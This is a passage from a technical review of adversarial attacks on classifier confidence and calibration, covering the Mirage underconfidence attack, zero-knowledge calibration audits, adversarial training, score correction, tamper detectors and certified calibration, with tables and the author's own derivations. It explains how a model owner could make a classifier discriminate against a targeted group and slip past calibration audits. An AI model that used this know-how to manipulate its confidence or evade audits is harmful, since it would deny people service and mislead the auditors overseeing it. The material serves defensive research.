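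On CIFAR-100, Mirage must also have changed the model's confidence in images other than the targeted willows. Willows make up 1% of the data, and changing the confidence of 1% of predictions can raise ECE by at most 0.02, but ECE rose by 0.116 (own derivation). Rabanser and colleagues observed a milder version of this effect, with lower confidence just outside the targeted region, and attribute it to the smoothness of neural networks.

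### Checking calibration without seeing the model

Mirage makes a model underconfident on the targeted group, so an auditor can look for predictions that are right more often than their confidence implies. But a lender may refuse to reveal its model, and the auditor then has no guarantee that the reported confidences came from that model.

Confidential Guardian, the researchers' reply to their own attack, uses zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof convinces another person that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The audit works as follows:

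1. The lender commits to its model cryptographically, which fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The auditor supplies a reference dataset with known correct answers.
3. For each example, the lender proves that its committed model produced the probabilities used in the audit.
4. The lender proves that it sorted the predictions into bins by confidence and added up the confidence and accuracy in each bin correctly.
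5. The auditor learns whether the calibration error in every bin is below an agreed tolerance, and nothing else.

A lender can't fake the outcome, even if it departs from the protocol. To protect actual applicants, however, it would also have to prove that each of their results came from the committed model. Otherwise it could show the auditor an uncorrupted model and use a different one on applicants.

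### What the audit detects

Checking each bin is much more sensitive than checking overall ECE. In the bin containing the target confidence, the calibration error after the attack was 0.585 on CIFAR-100, 0.372 on the synthetic data, 0.329 on UTKFace, 0.114 on Credit and 0.092 on Adult.

The errors on Credit and Adult are much smaller than the attack's effect on the group. On Credit, the model classified 94% of the group correctly, so a confidence of 0.60 would be too low by 0.34 (own calculation). The error in the bin is probably smaller because the bin also contains honest predictions. In a two-class task, many ordinary borderline cases have a confidence near 0.6, and they mask the attack's effect on the bin's error.

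Choosing the tolerance is therefore difficult. Rabanser and colleagues suggest allowing an ECE of perhaps 0.01 to 0.03, since no real model is perfectly calibrated. With a tolerance of 0.03 for overall ECE, the attacked Credit and Adult models would pass, at 0.029 and 0.023. The models for the other three datasets would fail even without the attack, at 0.033 to 0.067.

Applying the same tolerance to every bin would catch all five attacked models, but those three honest models would still fail, because an overall ECE above 0.03 means that at least one bin has an error above 0.03. Chance can also make a bin fail, since in a bin of 50 predictions with a true accuracy of 60%, the measured accuracy typically differs from 60% by about seven percentage points (own calculation).

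The researchers acknowledge that a failed audit does not prove dishonesty and should lead to further investigation. An auditor who already suspects discrimination against a particular group could measure the model's calibration on that group separately, so that other borderline cases do not dilute the result.

An owner can make the attack harder to detect by choosing a larger $\beta$, but this also makes the attack less useful. On Credit, raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered the error in the targeted bin from 0.114 to 0.073 and raised the overlap from 0.12 to 0.28.

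A lender that doesn't mind wrong labels has another way to pass a calibration check. With $\beta = 0$ on Credit, ECE was only 0.014 because the model was unsure and often wrong about the targeted group. Rabanser and colleagues say that an accuracy audit easily detects this version. The audit would have to examine the group separately, though, since accuracy fell from 94% to 51% in the group but by only 0.75 percentage points overall.

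The same audit could reveal a model that its owner had trained to be overconfident, since overconfidence is also a calibration error. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, notes that people can manipulate uncertainty to hide errors as well as to deny service. The Mirage experiments test only denial of service.

### The cost and the reference data

The proofs are practical for small models but very slow for image networks. The researchers timed the proofs for the tabular models on a laptop and estimated the time for the larger networks. The last column shows their time per example multiplied by the size of their reference sets (own calculation).

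| Dataset | Reference examples | Time per example | Data exchanged per example | Whole audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 9,000 | 0.42 seconds | 2.79 MB | 1 hour, 25 GB |
| Adult | 9,769 | 0.73 seconds | 4.84 MB | 2 hours, 47 GB |
| UTKFace | 4,741 | 333 seconds | 1.27 GB | 18 days, 6 TB |

A bank can easily run an hour of computation. For an image network, the auditor would have to use fewer examples or spread the work over many computers. With fewer examples, the estimated error in each bin is less certain, and a small targeted group may contribute only a few examples.

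The audit also depends on whether the reference set includes people from the targeted group. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by removing increasing shares of the group from the set, and detection became steadily less reliable on every dataset. When they removed all of its members, a slight underconfidence remained, probably from people just outside the group.

This favours the lender, because it knows which group it has targeted and the auditor may not. The Credit group combined an age limit, a credit-score limit and a loan purpose, and made up about 194 of the 9,000 reference examples (own calculation). A smaller or less varied reference set could easily contain almost no examples from this group. The protocol also allows the institution to provide the reference data, which is cheaper, but the researchers recommend this only where the auditor can trust the institution to supply a representative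 sample.

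## Does adversarial training protect confidence?

An honest owner can also use training to make a model harder to attack. The standard method is adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the developer searches for the small changes that raise the model's loss the most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

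Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\delta$ for the change to an image $x$ with label $y$. Adversarial training aims to stop attackers from changing predicted labels, and researchers disagree about whether it also protects confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv tested one adversarially trained network in 2021 and found no significant gain. Ledda and colleagues argued in 2024 that such networks already resist attacks on uncertainty and need no special defence. Each view seems partly right. Adversarial training makes confidence harder to change, but it often leaves a model badly underconfident, and tests so far don't show that it stops a strong attacker from scrambling the ranking of predictions by confidence.

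### A gain that disappears at a larger budget

Galil and El-Yaniv ran ACE, their maximum miscalibration attack, on two versions of EfficientNetB0. The standard version classified 77.67% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and the adversarially trained one 76.56%. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, and lower values are better. I calculated the last two rows from the accuracies.

| Attack | Budget | Standard | Adversarially trained |
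|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| White-box | 0.00005 | 81.0 | 78.5 |
| White-box | 0.0005 | 291.5 | 144.7 |
| White-box | 0.005 | 553.3 | 569.9 |
| Black-box | 0.0005 | 78.8 | 77.9 |
| Black-box | 0.005 | 185.1 | 127.3 |
| Black-box | 0.05 | 300.9 | 295.5 |
| Random order | | 223 | 234 |
| Worst possible | | 558 | 574 |

With full access and a budget of 0.0005, the attacker made the standard network's ranking of its predictions worse than random, while the adversarially trained network still ranked its own fairly well. At a budget of 0.005, adversarial training no longer helped, and both rankings were within 1% of the worst possible.

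Rounding in ordinary image files would erase most changes made with a budget of 0.0005, so that gain has little practical value. The black-box result at 0.005 matters more. The attack raised AURC by 54 on the adversarially trained network and by 116 on the standard one. "No significant gain" is a fair summary of the results at the largest budgets but understates the benefit at smaller ones.

Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that adversarial training concentrates on images with a very high loss or a flipped label, which take relatively large perturbations to create. They propose training on ACE itself or with various smaller perturbation budgets. But their explanation fits the results poorly, because the network resisted small perturbations and failed against larger ones.

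ACE's step-halving may partly explain why adversarial training fails to protect confidence. ACE halves a step that would change the predicted label, so it can take longer steps when labels are harder to flip. At a white-box budget of 0.005, the average step was 0.0032 on the adversarially trained network and 0.0026 on the standard one.

The choice of network also limits what this test can show. The network was trained with AdvProp, which uses adversarial images as extra training data to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs. Developers who want a network to withstand attacks usually train it much more aggressively against them.

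### The argument from two classes

Ledda and colleagues begin with a theorem about two classes, A and B. If a share $z$ of the inputs identical to $x$ belongs to class A, ordinary training minimises the loss when the model gives A a probability of $z$.

Now suppose an attacker can lower the probability of whichever class is correct by $\beta$. If the model gives A a probability of $\alpha$, the attacker can reduce it to $\alpha - \beta$ when the label is A. When the label is B, the attacker can reduce B's probability to $1 - \alpha - \beta$. The average loss is

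$$L(\alpha) = -z\ln(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\ln(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{z}{\alpha-\beta} = \frac{1-z}{1-\alpha-\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what this does to the prediction:

$$\alpha - \tfrac12 = (1-2\beta)\,\big(z-\tfrac12\big)$$

Adversarial training therefore multiplies the prediction's distance from one half by $1 - 2\beta$. With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best output is 0.82, and the distance shrinks from 0.40 to 0.32. If the model instead output the true probability of 0.9, the attacker could reduce B's probability to zero, making the loss infinite in the one case in ten where B is correct.

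Moving the predicted probability towards one half raises entropy, in this example from 0.33 to 0.47 out of a maximum of 0.69. Ledda and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained models resist attacks in both directions. An overconfidence attack has to lower entropy by more, because the entropy starts higher. An underconfidence attack can reach maximum entropy only at the decision boundary, and adversarial training reduces the number of inputs an attacker can push that far.

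### Does higher entropy mean more robustness?

The derivation treats $\beta$ as a constant, although Ledda and colleagues define it from the model's own outputs, which change during training. $\beta$ can't be constant everywhere because, for example, no attacker can lower a class's probability by 0.1 if it is only 0.05.

This assumption can even determine the direction of the result. Suppose the attacker can instead change the margin between the two raw scores by a fixed amount $s$. Writing $u = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$, the best output then satisfies (own derivation)

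$$(1-z)\,u^2 - (2z-1)\,e^{s}\,u - z = 0$$

For $z = 0.9$ and $s = 1$, this gives $\alpha = 0.957$, so adversarial training would make the model more confident. Adversarial training again pulls the output towards one half if the amount by which the attacker can change the margin grows with the margin, as it does when one scales up the weights of a linear model. If the attacker can always change the margin by half its size, the best output for $z = 0.9$ is about 0.84 (own calculation). The theorem's conclusion is plausible for real networks, but it doesn't follow from adversarial training alone.

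Even where entropy starts higher, an attacker may be able to move confidence as far as in a standard model. Suppose an attacker can shift a probability by 0.1 in either direction on both models in the example. The standard model's confidence can then range from 0.80 to 1.00 and the adversarially trained model's from 0.72 to 0.92. Both ranges are 0.20 wide, but in entropy the first is 0.50 wide and the second only 0.31 (own calculation). Entropy changes slowly when the probability is near one half, so measuring uncertainty by entropy makes an underconfident model look more robust.

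Higher entropy before the attack helps against an attacker who must get past a fixed confidence cutoff. Recalibrating the model, or lowering the cutoff so that enough predictions pass, removes some of this protection. Higher entropy offers no obvious protection against an attacker who only wants wrong predictions to rank above right ones in confidence.

The argument about underconfidence is also weaker with more than two classes, because a decision boundary is no longer the point of maximum entropy. For example, a ten-class output with 0.28 for the top class and 0.08 for each of the others has an entropy of 2.17, close to the maximum of 2.30, although no other class is near the top one. An attacker may therefore make the output very uncertain without bringing the input near a boundary. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only two classes and an idealised end point of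 training, and they describe it as a compass for research.

### Measuring the range an attacker can reach

Ledda and colleagues' measure of robustness doesn't depend on the theorem. For each input, they find the lowest and highest entropy that an attacker can reach within the budget. They call this range the uncertainty span, and its average width over a dataset is the mean uncertainty span (MUS):

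$$\text{MUS} = \mathbb{E}\big[H(f(x+\delta^{\uparrow})) - H(f(x+\delta^{\downarrow}))\big]$$

Here $\delta^{\uparrow}$ is the change that raises entropy the most (an underconfidence attack), and $\delta^{\downarrow}$ is the change that lowers it the most (an overconfidence attack). The span is useful because it covers many attack goals at once. For example, a maximum miscalibration attack uses the upper end for correct predictions and the lower end for wrong ones.

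The paper's notation for the two attacks is inconsistent. Its text correctly states that overconfidence attacks minimise uncertainty, but its formula for them uses "arg max", and its formula for underconfidence attacks uses "arg min". The next sentence also matches the arrows to the wrong attacks. The loss functions that the researchers used make the intended definitions clear. One pushes the output towards certainty in the predicted label, and the other pushes it towards equal probabilities for all classes. This report's definitions match those losses and are the only ones that make the span positive.

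Neither loss requires the label to stay the same, so the underconfidence attack may flip some labels.

### Results on 23 robust networks

The researchers tested 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 8 ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy under attack. They attacked 8,000 images from each dataset with 150 steps of projected gradient descent. They used RobustBench's perturbation budgets, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

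The table shows ten of the networks under the paper's labels, where C stands for CIFAR-10 and I for ImageNet. The fifth column gives MUS divided by the maximum possible entropy, as calculated for this report. A positive signed ECE means underconfidence.

| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | MUS | Share of maximum | Signed ECE: no attack / underconfidence / overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
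| C10, neural ODE | 93.7% | 64.2% | 0.149 | 6% | −0.01 / −0.01 / −0.05 |
| C2, ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 | 15% | 0.39 / 0.44 / 0.29 |
| C6, WideResNet | 93.3% | 70.7% | 0.374 | 16% | 0.27 / 0.39 / 0.20 |
| C4, WideResNet | 88.7% | 66.1% | 0.555 | 24% | 0.09 / 0.17 / −0.01 |
| C1, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 | 36% | 0.09 / 0.22 / −0.06 |
| C14, WideResNet | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 | 40% | 0.15 / 0.33 / 0.04 |
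| I8, ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 | 20% | 0.16 / 0.24 / 0.02 |
| I6, Swin-L | 78.9% | 59.6% | 1.797 | 26% | 0.16 / 0.27 / 0.07 |
| I4, ResNet-50 | 55.6% | 26.2% | 2.033 | 29% | −0.01 / 0.11 / −0.28 |
| I1, ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 | 33% | 0.06 / 0.20 / −0.20 |

The results largely matched the theorem's main prediction. Before any attack, 21 of the 23 networks were underconfident. The overconfidence attack made only five of the CIFAR-10 networks and four of the ImageNet ones overconfident on average. It brought average confidence closer to accuracy in 18 of the 23 networks (own count).

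C2's resistance comes with underconfidence, even when there is no attack. C2 classifies 86% of the photographs correctly, but its average confidence is only about 0.47, so at most about half of its predictions can have a confidence above 0.9 (own calculation). A clinic that kept its usual cutoff of 0.9 would send at least about half of all cases to a doctor.

C2 also shows that a high starting entropy can make a network look more robust than it is. It has the second-smallest entropy span of the CIFAR-10 networks but ranks only 13th of 15 for accuracy under attack. The problem is clearer with C4 and C6. If accuracy stayed the same, the difference between the signed errors under the two attacks is roughly how far the attacker could move average confidence. This difference is 0.18 for C4 and 0.19 for C6, but C4's entropy span is almost 50% larger than C6's (own calculation).

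C10 has the smallest span, but Ledda and colleagues mark its result as unreliable. They used only gradient attacks, and C10 contains a neural ODE, a component known to give such attacks misleading directions.

They report a slight correlation between higher accuracy under attack and a smaller uncertainty span, setting aside a few exceptions. With all the networks included, the rank correlation is 0.43 for CIFAR-10 and 0.55 for ImageNet (own calculation). Both are in the expected direction, but with so few networks, either could be due to chance. An engineer can't safely choose a network for its uncertainty from the RobustBench ranking.

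The biggest gap in the evidence is that the results tables include only robust networks. Without an undefended network, they can't show how much adversarial training helped. For that comparison, Ledda and colleagues rely on their 2023 experiments, in which small perturbations could make predictions on unfamiliar images look more certain than predictions on familiar ones.

### Unfamiliar images

They tested this case on six of the CIFAR-10 networks. They mixed the 8,000 familiar photographs with 800 unfamiliar images and lowered the entropy of the networks' predictions on the unfamiliar images only. (According to the table's caption, they used underconfidence attacks, but those would have made the unfamiliar images easier to spot.) In one test the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, and in the other they were CIFAR-100 photographs from ten classes the networks had not learned.

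The table gives AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar image has higher entropy than a familiar one. The budget was 8/255.

| Network | New classes, before | New classes, after | Digits, before | Digits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.830 | 0.676 | 0.777 | 0.745 |
| C5 | 0.823 | 0.655 | 0.668 | 0.599 |
| C6 | 0.836 | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.589 |
| C9 | 0.818 | 0.642 | 0.724 | 0.635 |
| C13 | 0.816 | 0.651 | 0.602 | 0.541 |
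| C14 | 0.840 | 0.348 | 0.943 | 0.914 |

Five networks kept some ability to recognise the new classes. This is better than the complete reversals on undefended networks, but the five would still be poor filters. With a cutoff that accepts 95% of the familiar photographs, they accepted 51% to 60% of the new-class photographs before the attack and 69% to 78% after it, while C14 accepted all of them.

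The results for digits were different. Most of the networks were already bad at recognising digits as unfamiliar, so the attack had less room to lower their performance. C14 was the best at this task both before and after the attack, despite having the largest span on ordinary photographs. A network's robustness evidently depends a great deal on which images the attacker wants to disguise.

### Training on calibration attacks

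Obadinma and colleagues compared defended and undefended networks. They also tried calibration attack adversarial training (CAAT), a defence close to the one Galil and El-Yaniv suggested. For each batch, CAAT makes one underconfident and one overconfident version of every image without changing its predicted label, then trains the network on both.

The researchers tested these networks with their black-box maximum miscalibration attack. It uses random search instead of gradients, so any resistance to it can't be due to misleading gradients. The table gives the ECE after the attack.

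| Network and dataset | Undefended | Standard adversarial training | CAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.504 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.397 | 0.079 | 0.264 |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 0.419 | 0.160 | 0.324 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.616 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.415 | 0.229 | 0.316 |

Both kinds of training helped in every row, which suggests that adversarial training gives confidence some protection. On CIFAR-100, however, standard adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.881 to 0.790 and still left an ECE of 0.431. CAAT kept accuracy at 0.842 but left an ECE of 0.504. The tradeoff was much better on traffic signs, where standard adversarial training cut the ECE by more than half and lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

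Surprisingly, training on calibration attacks (CAAT) protected calibration less than ordinary adversarial training did, though the comparison was uneven. Ordinary adversarial training used a perturbation budget of 0.1, twice the attacker's, while CAAT used 0.05. CAAT also trained on the gradient version of the attack, which had been far weaker than the random search on CIFAR-100.

The overconfident images that make up half of CAAT's training set may also have contributed very little to training. A network usually classifies most of its training images correctly, and raising its confidence in a correct prediction lowers the loss, so the overconfident versions of those images leave almost nothing to correct (own inference).

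Cheng and colleagues propose inverse adversarial training, which avoids this problem. It trains the network on images that it labels correctly but with low confidence. They intend it for use alongside ordinary adversarial training, which they think neglects underconfidence. Their draft gives no usable comparison of the results.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) argue in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* that standard adversarial training prepares a model for one worst-case attack and has no built-in way to protect the model's full set of probabilities. Their method trains on a distribution of possible attacks, for example by varying the attack's settings. For each training image, it maximises the average probability of the correct label over the attacked versions. This resembles Galil and El-Yaniv's idea of varying the budget. Arce and colleagues report that their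 method can protect against kinds of attack absent from training.

Obadinma and colleagues also attacked three CIFAR-100 networks from RobustBench. The attacks raised the networks' ECE only to between 0.209 and 0.248, but it was already between 0.137 and 0.190 beforehand, compared with 0.052 for the undefended ResNet-50. One of the three classified only 62% of the images correctly. The researchers consider such networks unsuitable for tasks that need good calibration, because they are poorly calibrated even without an attack.

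### Why the results conflict

| | Galil and El-Yaniv | Ledda and colleagues | Obadinma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained networks | One, from AdvProp | 23 from RobustBench | Their own, and three from RobustBench |
| Largest budget | 0.005 white-box, 0.05 black-box | 0.031 on CIFAR-10, 0.016 on ImageNet | 0.05 |
| Search | One gradient direction | 150 gradient steps | Up to 1,000 random changes |
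| Label has to stay the same | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main measure | Ranking | Entropy span and signed ECE | ECE |
| Undefended network in the results | Yes | No | Yes |

Differences in the attacker's budget can't explain the whole conflict. Ledda and colleagues describe their networks as robust, even though on ImageNet they allowed perturbations three times as large as the ones that ruined the AdvProp network's ranking.

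The size of the perturbations used in training probably matters more. Obadinma and colleagues got their best results from a network trained on perturbations twice as large as the attacker's. They attacked the RobustBench networks with perturbations about 60% larger than the 8/255 those networks were built to resist, and the networks remained fairly robust. An AdvProp network is a much weaker test of adversarial training because its developers were aiming for accuracy on ordinary images.

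The choice of measure may matter just as much, because a network can keep a moderate entropy span and still lose its ranking. In the test with new classes, attacking only the unfamiliar photographs lowered the average AUROC of the five more resistant networks from 0.82 to 0.66. A maximum miscalibration attacker would attack both groups. If it also raised the entropy of the familiar photographs by as much, and both sets of entropies followed bell curves of equal width, AUROC would fall to about 0.46, slightly worse than guessing (own estimate). The ranking of right and wrong predictions could behave differently, but by this estimate Ledda and colleagues' results are compatible with the kind of damage Galil and El-Yaniv measured.

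None of the three studies measured AURC on a strongly robust network under a many-step attack that preserves the predicted labels. A fair test would compare such a network with an undefended one of the same design, after recalibrating both so that underconfidence is not mistaken for robustness. It should also cover uncertainty estimates other than entropy. Ledda and colleagues tested only single networks with no separate measure of epistemic uncertainty, because robust Bayesian models are hard to find, and left those models to future work.

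## Tests of recalibration, detection and formal guarantees

A developer can correct a network's confidence scores, screen its inputs for tampering, or calculate how much harm an attack could do, all without retraining the network. In experiments, the best correction cut the calibration error after an attack by at least 64%, but it did so by reporting high confidence for almost every prediction. It also can't restore the ranking of predictions by confidence once an attack has scrambled it. Detectors were usually worse at spotting label-preserving attacks than ordinary ones, and the formal guarantees either cover only tiny perturbations or allow large errors.

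### Correcting the scores

Obadinma and colleagues tested five ways of correcting confidence scores against their black-box maximum miscalibration attack:

- Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by whichever constant gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on clean validation images.
- Multi-domain temperature scaling estimates a separate constant for each image. The researchers fitted it on 500 validation images in three versions: clean, attacked to lower confidence, and attacked to raise it.
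- Spline calibration fits a smooth curve to clean validation data and uses it to replace each confidence score with a better calibrated one.
- Compression scaling, the researchers' own method, moves every confidence score into a narrow range near 1.
- Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) slightly alters the raw scores to mislead anyone who is searching by trial and error. A change that really lowers confidence can appear to raise it, so the attacker discards it.

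The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) after the attack for five of the six combinations of network and dataset.

| Correction | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | ResNet-50, traffic signs | ViT, CIFAR-100 | ViT, Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 | 0.616 | 0.415 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 | 0.568 | 0.313 |
| Multi-domain temperature scaling | 0.617 | 0.319 | 0.468 | 0.542 | 0.272 |
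| Splines | 0.681 | 0.104 | 0.129 | 0.405 | 0.071 |
| AAA | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.200 | 0.196 |
| Compression scaling | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.137 | 0.068 |

Compression scaling had the lowest ECE in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The exception was ResNet-50 on traffic signs, where AAA had a lower ECE. Splines varied the most. They had the highest ECE for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, but came within 0.003 of the lowest for ViT on Caltech-101.

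Temperature scaling worsened calibration for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, probably because it moved the scores in the wrong direction. The network was slightly overconfident on clean images (average confidence 0.916, accuracy 0.881), so temperature scaling learned to lower its confidence. After the attack, confidence on correct predictions was already far too low, and the correction lowered it further. The correction helped a little in the other four columns. In three of them, the network had been underconfident on clean images, so temperature scaling had learned to raise its scores (own inference).

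Multi-domain temperature scaling should avoid this problem because it adjusts to each image, but it failed. Obadinma and colleagues think this was partly because it couldn't identify which kind of attack an image had undergone. They also tried two training methods, one that penalises gaps between confidence and accuracy and one that searches for weights in regions where the loss is uniformly low. Neither method changed the post-attack ECE much.

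AAA worsens calibration even without an attack. On clean images, it raised ViT's ECE from 0.064 to 0.106 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.137 to 0.189 on Caltech-101. On Caltech-101, the attack then added only 0.007, so nearly all the calibration error measured under attack was already present on clean images.

### Why compression lowers ECE

Obadinma and colleagues reason that an accurate network is usually confident, so an attack does most of its damage by lowering confidence in correct predictions. Compression scaling raises those scores again. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into 15 bins and usually compress all scores into the top three or four. With three bins, every score falls between 0.8 and 1, and linear compression would change a confidence of $p$ to $0.8 + 0.2p$.

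One can check this against the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. The ECE and average confidence after the attack imply that correct predictions had an average confidence of at most 0.44, and wrong ones at least 0.95 (own derivation). Compression raises 0.44 to 0.89 and 0.95 to 0.99. For correct predictions, which make up 88% of all predictions, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.56 to 0.11. This gives an ECE of about 0.216, close to the reported 0.218 (own calculation).

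Compression also limits how much an attack can raise ECE. If every score lies between 0.8 and 1, no label-preserving attack on this network can push ECE above about 0.30, compared with 0.99 without compression (own calculation). Reporting a confidence of 0.88 for every image would give an ECE of zero before and after the attack, but the scores would be useless for deciding which predictions to check.

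Compression keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't restore an inverted ranking. In the example, wrong predictions still score 0.99 and correct ones 0.89. Obadinma and colleagues assumed that an attack would largely preserve the order, because raising confidence is slow and wrong predictions would seldom get very high scores. They suggested that users could still reject the predictions with the lowest confidence. The assumption fails on these figures, and users who did this would mostly reject correct answers.

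Compression also changes which photographs a fixed cutoff refers to a doctor. Suppose a network labels a melanoma "mole" with a confidence of 0.55, and the clinic refers everything below 0.90. Compression raises the score to 0.91, so the clinic doesn't refer the photograph, even without an attack. To refer the same photographs as before, the clinic would have to raise its cutoff to 0.98 (own calculation).

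The reported results on clean images are hard to reconcile with this. Even compression would raise ResNet-50's average confidence from 0.916 to 0.983, about ten percentage points above its accuracy, but the reported ECE for clean images is only 0.051, almost the same as without the defence. Perhaps the researchers set the compression differently for clean and attacked images. A deployed system could do that only if it could identify the attacked images.

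### Attackers who know about the defence

Carlini and Wagner evaded the dropout detector with an attack designed for it. None of the corrections above was tested against an attack tailored to it.

The attacker in the compression test probably saw the original scores, not the compressed ones (own inference). The underconfidence attack stops when the top two classes are almost tied, which can't happen if compression always gives the top class at least 0.8. Yet the attack took about 64 queries on average, compared with 73 on the undefended network. Hiding the original scores would give little protection, because compression preserves their order and an attacker could run much the same search on the compressed scores with a different stopping rule.

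AAA's good results are even weaker evidence about other attackers. AAA is designed to mislead searches that use the classifier's scores, and Obadinma and colleagues tested it against such a search. An attacker with full access can avoid the altered scores by computing gradients from the unaltered network. Altered scores wouldn't mislead Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box attack either, because it doesn't use the target's scores.

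### Detecting the altered images

Instead of correcting the scores, a system could refuse suspicious images. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors on attacks against ResNet-50:

- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) looks at how an image's nearest neighbours spread out around it in each layer of the network.
- The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the nearest class, allowing for how much each feature normally varies.
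- SpectralDefense splits the image into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform and looks for unusual amounts of either.

Each detector feeds its measurements into a simple classifier that separates attacked images from normal ones. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100. "Ordinary" attacks try to change the label.

| Dataset and detector | Random search: ordinary | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Gradient: ordinary | Underconfidence | Overconfidence |
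|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, LID | 90.1 | 54.2 | 63.9 | 93.7 | 64.5 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | 99.8 | 90.2 | 78.1 | 99.3 | 83.1 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100, spectral | 100 | 70.5 | 52.3 | 100 | 74.9 | 94.2 |
| Traffic signs, LID | 86.3 | 71.4 | 72.5 | 95.7 | 88.8 | 94.6 |
| Traffic signs, Mahalanobis | 95.5 | 83.7 | 74.4 | 100 | 94.6 | 97.9 |
| Traffic signs, spectral | 99.1 | 83.0 | 50.4 | 99.4 | 94.8 | 99.0 |

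The spectral detector's performance dropped the most. It detected ordinary random-search attacks on CIFAR-100 perfectly, but its AUC was 70.5 for the underconfidence version and 52.3 for the overconfidence version.

Detection may have failed on overconfidence attacks partly because there was little to detect. The random search stopped almost at once on many photographs and must have left them nearly identical to the originals (own inference). An attacker cares more about wrong predictions with low confidence. Raising their confidence takes more work and might be easier to detect.

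The detectors still worked well in several cases. Against the gradient version of the overconfidence attack, all three scored between 88.7 and 99.0 on every dataset, including Caltech-101. On traffic signs, they scored at least 87 against every gradient attack, and the spectral detector scored 99.0 against maximum miscalibration. The Mahalanobis detector scored 90.2 against the random-search underconfidence attack on CIFAR-100.

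Even that result might not be good enough in practice. The detector classified 80.5% of the images in that test correctly. If it made errors at the same rate on clean and attacked images, and one image in 1,000 was an attack, it would raise about 240 false alarms for every attack it caught (own calculation). In a clinic, those false alarms would cause many needless referrals, which is what an underconfidence attacker wants.

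These results probably overstate how well the detectors work. For LID and the Mahalanobis detector, the researchers tried several settings and reported the best one, while the attacker made no attempt to evade detection. People inspecting the network would probably be no better at spotting an attack, because the researchers' heat maps of the parts of an image that most influenced the label barely changed after one.

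### A Bayesian defence

Arce and colleagues tested their Bayesian framework on MNIST digits. One version, MIX, trains on images with random noise and images that an attacker has altered in three ways, one of which targets entropy. Another, NN50, trains a second network to generate the attacks. Two "purification" versions estimate which training images a suspicious image could have come from and average the predictions for those images, without changing how the classifier is trained.

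The entropy attack was designed to make the model as uncertain as possible. Its L2 budget of 2, if spread evenly, would change each pixel by about 18 brightness steps (own calculation). The offline version of purification weights all networks drawn from the posterior equally, while the online version gives more weight to those that best explain the altered image.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | NLL, clean | NLL, attacked |
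|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| MIX | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| NN50 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Online purification | 0.89 | 0.88 | 3.46 | 3.38 |
| Offline purification | 0.87 | 0.86 | 10.18 | 9.69 |

MIX kept more of its accuracy than the undefended model, but its NLL was no better. NLL normally improves with accuracy, so MIX's probabilities were, if anything, worse than its accuracy would suggest. MIX's training had also included an entropy attack at half the budget, so this wasn't a test against an unfamiliar threat.

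The attack barely affected the purification methods because their probabilities were already very poor. Giving all ten digits equal probability would produce an NLL of 2.30 (own calculation), which is better than either method achieved on clean images. Online purification also took about 2.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for an ordinary prediction.

Another test used an equal mix of digits and pictures of clothing. The attacker raised entropy on the digits while trying to change their labels, and lowered entropy on the clothing. The system then discarded the half of the pictures with the highest entropy. MIX and NN50 had the highest accuracy on the remaining pictures at every attack strength, so these defences can help a filter even when they don't improve NLL. In both tests, the attacker was free to change labels and did not try to raise confidence on misclassified digits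 while lowering it on correctly classified ones.

### Certified calibration

Passing a test shows only that a defence withstood the attacks tried, whereas a certificate covers every attack within a stated budget, including those by attackers who know about the defence.

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* starts from randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the network's answers. Averaging makes the output change slowly as the image changes, so one can calculate an L2 distance within which no perturbation can change the label or move the confidence below a lower limit $l_n$ or above an upper limit $u_n$. These limits hold with high probability.

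The worst attack then puts every correct prediction at its lower limit and every wrong one at its upper limit, which is maximum miscalibration. For a version of the Brier score that uses only the top class, this gives an exact maximum over the allowed confidences:

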